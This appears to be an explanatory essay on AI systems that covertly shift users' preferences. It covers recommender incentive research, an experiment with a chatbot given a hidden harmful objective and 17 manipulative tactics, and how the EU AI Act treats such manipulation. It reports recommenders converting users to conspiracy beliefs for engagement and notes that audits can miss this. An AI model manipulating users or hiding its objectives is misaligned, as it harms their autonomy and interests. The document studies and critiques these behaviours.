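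A stronger reason to think AI could outdo psychologists is that an average near zero may hide opposite effects. In Duff's experiment, students who were browsing a news site came to like the logos on it more, and students who were searching it came to like them less. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving an average change of −0.06 points. A platform can often tell whether someone is browsing or searching, and could show the logos only to people who are browsing. Other weak effects might also hide opposite responses, but a platform would need some way to predict who will respond, and Duff's result needs replication.

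Optimisation has also produced at least one effect that people would have struggled to design by hand. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes subtle changes to pictures, designed to make neural networks mistake one thing for another. In one test, people who saw the altered pictures had to choose quickly between two wrong labels, and they were more likely to choose the one the alteration was designed to suggest. Software can therefore use a model of human vision to find features that influence people. But the changes affected what people thought they saw, not what they liked, and only when they had little time to look.

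A system would also need feedback on whether it had changed someone's values. Platforms get billions of clicks a day to learn from, but a change in values might show up only in surveys months later. A company could run those surveys, though most have more reason to optimise for clicks and purchases. Any change in values would then be a side effect, and researchers have begun to model how that might happen.

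### Systems that gain by changing their users

A news app that earns money from clicks can get more of them by learning what its users like. It can also get more if its users become easier to please, or if the hard-to-please ones leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes this second way of getting clicks and proposes tests for whether a learning system will use it. A change in how developers train the system may be enough to make it do so, even if they don't intend it.

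*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100 by his own standards. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. Showing him nothing scores zero. The total returns to zero after two conspiracy theories and is positive from the third onward. A system trained to maximise the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

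They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the system's long-run average score would be higher with the new preferences than with the old ones, changing the person's preferences is the best policy for any system that plans far enough ahead.

The incentive can survive even if the influence is very weak. Suppose each conspiracy theory has only a 1% chance of converting Bob. Each attempt loses 100 points, but a conversion earns 100 points at every later step, so an attempt gains an average of one point per later step. A system would then need to plan a little over 100 steps ahead, instead of three, to gain from trying to change Bob. The incentive goes away only if the influence is zero or fades before the gains exceed the loss.

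Short-sighted systems aren't always safer. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight possible goals for such systems and find problems with all of them, such as rewarding unwanted influence. Their most cautious proposal allows the system to influence a person only if, whichever preferences she ended up with, she would prefer the result to having no system at all, so the system would do nothing in Bob's case.

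These results are about incentives, which a system may never act on. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it. A system has an incentive to change its users' preferences if their later preferences affect its score. It acts on that incentive only if it behaves differently from how it would if its recommendations couldn't change those preferences.

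Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, showed in a simulation that a recommender can learn to exploit the effect of exposure on preferences. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another planned ahead. They also tested a version of the second with a penalty for moving users away from the preferences they started with or would have developed under random recommendations.

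| Recommender | Engagement | Value of its choices by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users ended up with content they would not originally have valued. The penalty fixed this and reduced engagement only modestly. However, all of these users were simulated. Carroll and colleagues gave them a tendency to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy, and made users with certain preferences more predictable and therefore more profitable. They say they chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would show, and that nobody had yet measured how much of this unwanted influence happens in practice.

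Every model of this kind needs a rule for how recommendations change people. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers either borrow one from earlier work or try to learn it from data. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, borrowed the mere exposure effect. In their model, each recommendation moves a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward the recommended item:

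new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

They mostly set γ to 0.1, so ten recommendations of the same item would move a user 65% of the way toward it. This effect is far stronger than any in the large experiments. Their support includes a study in which each exposure to an invented product raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Van Dessel and colleagues' much larger experiments found a total gain of 0.13 points on a nine-point scale.

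Curmei and colleagues also include a pull back toward each person's usual preferences, which they set at 0.01. If a recommender keeps showing one item, the two effects balance when the user's preferences have moved a fraction γ/(γ + 0.01) of the way toward it, where γ is the strength of the exposure effect. With γ at 0.1, that is 91% of the way. If the exposure effect is 100 times weaker, at 0.001, it is 9%. The model can therefore predict a large change in preferences or a small one, depending on a number that nobody has measured on a real platform. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs testing on real data and does not distinguish between seeing an item and reading or watching it.

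The replication failures weaken the claim that unattended exposure changes preferences, but not the general argument about incentives to change people. A user may read every conspiracy theory with full attention and be persuaded by what it says. The incentive exists as long as some way of changing people has effects that last long enough to be worthwhile.

Curmei and colleagues cite studies of real recommenders that did not find the strong push toward extremes that some models predict. Fear of hidden persuasion has exceeded the evidence before, when Vicary's worthless sales figures led to bans on subliminal advertising. But audits that look only at what a platform recommends could miss a change in what its users want. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that kept pushing simulated users in whichever direction their preferences were already moving. It increased both engagement and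 the variety of what they consumed, so a company that tracked only those two measures would have considered it an improvement.

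## What do laws and warnings against hidden influence cover?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some AI systems that influence people covertly. A company that breaks this rule can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The text mentions subliminal techniques first, but using one is not enough to break the rule. All of these conditions must hold when someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system:

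1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how regulators should apply these conditions, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Subliminal techniques include images flashed too briefly to notice and words masked by other sounds. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines free choice, often by exploiting a cognitive bias. For example, a system might use someone's personal data to write messages aimed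 at their weaknesses. A deceptive technique uses false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud.

The EU AI Act can cover manipulation even if nobody intended it. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques in systems intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as unintended effects. For example, a system may learn to manipulate people because this improved its ratings in training. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

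A distortion is "material" if the influence is substantial. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed, but they need good reason, based partly on existing science, to think it could change. They normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, as in consumer law, but can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It would be legal under this rule because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

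Personalised advertising is also legal in itself. The Commission regards personalised recommendations as persuasion if the system is open about how it works and gives users control. Data protection law may also require users' consent. The Commission considers a system manipulative if it secretly detects shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Even that system would break Article 5(1)(a) only if it was likely to cause significant harm.

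### Recent changes and an older ban

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Neither prohibition concerns hidden influence.

National regulators do most of the enforcement. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Inspections alone don't show that anyone broke the rule on manipulation. Since 2 August, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But the case described in Euronews'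 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users.

Europe also has an older, simpler rule for advertising. Radel-Cormann (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI practices* that Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques. An advertiser who hides a brand name in a television commercial breaks this rule even if nobody suffers significant harm. The rule covers only commercial communications in audiovisual media, so it doesn't apply to a writing assistant.

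### Applying the rule to three cases

Regulators have to judge each case on its facts, but the conditions suggest some likely answers:

| Case | Prohibited technique? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inserts a soft drink's name into a video for ten milliseconds | Subliminal, if it can influence people at all | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| A writing assistant's suggestions secretly favour one side | Probably manipulative if someone planned the slant | Arguable | Hard to show |
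| A shop puts an AI summary above customer reviews | Not from its position alone | Possible if the summary is slanted | Only if the product could do serious damage |

Flashing a soft drink's name too briefly to notice is the clearest example of a subliminal technique, but it probably doesn't break the AI Act. The Commission says a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour, and the evidence that hidden brand names influence choices is mixed. Even if the flash worked, it would only lead some thirsty people to choose a different drink. The older directive would still prohibit it in a television commercial.

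A more serious example from the Commission is a chatbot that uses flashed images and inaudible sounds to push people into very harmful financial decisions. That would meet the harm condition, but there is far less evidence that flashed images can make people take out ruinous loans than that they can affect a choice of drink. The guidelines state that flashed images can influence attitudes and behaviour, but cite no experiments to support this.

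If a company secretly instructs its writing assistant to oppose fracking, that planned, hidden influence fits the description of a manipulative technique well. The suggestions would be harder to call deceptive if every sentence were true, although the Commission notes that EU consumer law can treat even accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions. If nobody planned the slant, the exception for incidental manipulation might apply.

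Shoppers can see where a summary is, and companies have an ordinary reason to put it first, which is to save people time. Placement alone is therefore weak grounds for alleging manipulation, although summaries influenced ratings more when they came first. A slant in the summary matters more. Wang and colleagues point out that a shop may want its summaries to play down complaints so that people still buy, and that shoppers may have no way to tell.

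If a summary praised a heater's low price but omitted reports that it catches fire, a regulator could argue that the summary meets every condition in Article 5(1)(a). If the summary only played down complaints about a camera, the harm would probably be too small. Consumer law is more useful for the camera because it doesn't require significant harm, only that a misleading practice is likely to change what an average customer buys.

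### What does "beyond a person's consciousness" mean?

The AI Act doesn't define "subliminal". The term clearly covers a word that people can't consciously see, but the Commission's list of examples also includes "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people fail to notice another. What they miss may be in plain view, like the gorilla in the basketball experiment.

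The Commission's general description is even wider, covering influence that people are unaware of, or whose workings or effects on their decisions, values or opinions they don't know. The test then becomes whether someone noticed the stimulus's influence, rather than the stimulus itself. Slanted writing suggestions could therefore count as subliminal even though the writer reads every word.

Some academic work on manipulation supports a test based on hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation by a hidden objective, not by hidden words or images, and draws on work by Michael Klenk and by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. The argument for this approach is that people can't resist an influence they don't know about, whether the message or its purpose is hidden. But it doesn't follow that "subliminal" should be defined the same way as manipulation.

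The wide reading also covers too much. People rarely know exactly how an advertisement, a film or a friend has influenced them, so nearly any influence could count as subliminal. FPF calls the reference to values and opinions highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply. The Commission says regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high.

The choice between the two readings matters most when nobody planned the slant. The Act's word "purposefully" applies to manipulative techniques but not to subliminal ones, so a wide reading could expose a company to the highest fines for a slant it didn't know about. The narrow reading seems better, and it would not excuse a company that planned the slant, because the suggestions could still count as manipulative.

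### Why a change of opinion rarely counts as harm

Suppose a popular assistant shifts opinions about a tax very slightly, but enough for 80,000 people in a population of ten million to switch sides. That could decide a close referendum. But changing their minds would not leave any of these people injured, poorer or distressed, and nobody could tell who they were.

In such a case, the Commission lets regulators consider how many people a system affects, how its effects build up, and indirect harm to society. But it says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". A tiny effect on each of ten million people would probably not meet that standard, even if the total effect were important. FPF similarly notes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

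A regulator would also have to explain why the change was harmful. If the assistant made people more favourable to the tax, supporters of the tax might call that an improvement. The regulator could avoid taking sides by objecting to the secrecy instead of the result, but Article 5(1)(a) requires harm as well as a prohibited technique. One advantage of a high threshold is that it makes it harder for governments to use the law against software that spreads opinions they dislike.

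Other EU laws cover part of this gap. According to the Commission, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to society from their algorithms. The political advertising regulation requires advertisers to get explicit consent before using personal data to target people online, and to disclose their use of AI. But a slant that nobody paid for may not count as advertising.

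### Should the law ban a technique that may not work?

A ban on subliminal messages can reasonably be defended even if they rarely influence anyone. An advertiser who hides a message is trying to get around people's judgement, which is disrespectful even if it fails. A ban would also place little burden on honest companies, because they have no good reason to hide words in a commercial. The existing experiments can't rule out small effects, and the Commission worries that virtual reality and devices connected to the brain could make subliminal manipulation more effective.

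But a ban can make a technique seem more powerful than it is, because people may assume that lawmakers wouldn't prohibit something that didn't work. They may also feel protected from hidden influence when the law does little about the visible text that is more likely to change their minds. And people may have good reasons to agree to a subliminal technique. The Commission gives the example of someone who knowingly uses one to learn a language.

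A ban on hidden messages in advertisements is worth keeping, because an inspector only has to find the message to enforce it. The AI Act's rule is harder to justify as protection against subliminal messages, because a regulator would have to show that a flashed word could lead someone to make a seriously harmful decision, and experiments have not shown this. The rule is more likely to be useful against visible manipulation and deception.

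### Labels and warnings

The AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label certain kinds of AI-generated content. Jarovsky explains that generative AI systems must mark their output in a form that other software can detect. This requirement has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August. Tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change a text's meaning are exempt.

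The exemption may cover a tool that corrects commas, but whether it covers one that reverses the writer's conclusion, as some models did in Abdulhai and colleagues' grammar test, is less clear. In any case, a mark meant to be read by software may never appear on the user's screen. Even with a visible label, the user would learn only that AI produced the text, not whether the text was slanted.

More specific warnings have had mixed results. They didn't reduce the influence of slanted writing suggestions, but a short notice did reduce the influence of openly persuasive chatbots. Wang and colleagues suggest that using a warning to make people more suspicious may not help, because those who already distrust AI summaries can still be influenced by them. Earlier research cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, because people may feel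 more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

### Exposing manipulation during a conversation

In October 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reported an experiment with an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. The 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The researchers had given the chatbot a harmful hidden objective, such as encouraging risky financial decisions, and a list of 17 manipulative tactics. Participants sent seven to ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how true a related statement was.

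After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under every reply that used one of the tactics. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden objective it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without any of these features.

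| Result | Ordinary chat | Chat with the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the chatbot's objective, out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| How biased the advice seemed, out of 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions, out of 7 | 5.02 | 3.51 |

The interface reduced the shift by 12 points, or 78%, with a margin of error of about four points after adjusting for the topic. Participants didn't need to confront the chatbot to benefit. About 40% of the messages from people using the interface contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who resisted less tended to shift more, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

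Some of the reduction may have occurred because people who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them didn't want to admit that it had changed their minds. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the interface worked, or whether the first notice alone would have been enough. It had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the interface would make people reject good advice too.

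The biggest practical problem is that the interface based its warnings on the chatbot's own plan, recorded before each reply, of which tactic and hidden objective to use. An outside tool would normally have only the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

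The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate, specific warnings can help during a conversation, but the researchers needed the chatbot's cooperation to produce them. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would have no reason to provide its plans. The experiment also covered only one session, and people might start to ignore the tags if they saw them every day.

### Proposals that still need testing

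Wang and colleagues propose showing people which source influenced them. A shop might tell a customer that she ranked the reviews as most helpful but changed her rating more after reading the summary. The researchers could work this out from participants' repeated ratings, but a real shop would have to interrupt customers with questions or guess from their behaviour. It is also unclear whether customers would change their minds after learning this.

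They also suggest that shops could warn customers when a summary is more positive or negative than the reviews, link each claim to the reviews behind it, or show some reviews before the summary. Their experiment found an effect of position, which gives some support to showing reviews first, but participants had to read both the reviews and the summary. On a real website, customers might scroll past the reviews to reach the summary.

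Outside audits could find a slant that no individual user would notice. Suppose a writing assistant favours one side of the fracking debate in 60% of its suggestions. A writer who sees five suggestions has about a one in three chance of seeing more for the other side. An auditor who collects 1,000 suggestions could estimate the share to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to clearly distinguish 60% from an even split.

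Auditors would still have to decide what an unslanted assistant should do. Equal numbers of suggestions for each side may be fair on the death penalty, but not on whether vaccines contain mind-control devices. Auditors would also need to see the same suggestions as real users, which is difficult if the assistant adapts to each person. An audit could measure only the slant, so researchers would still need experiments to find out how much it changes people's opinions.
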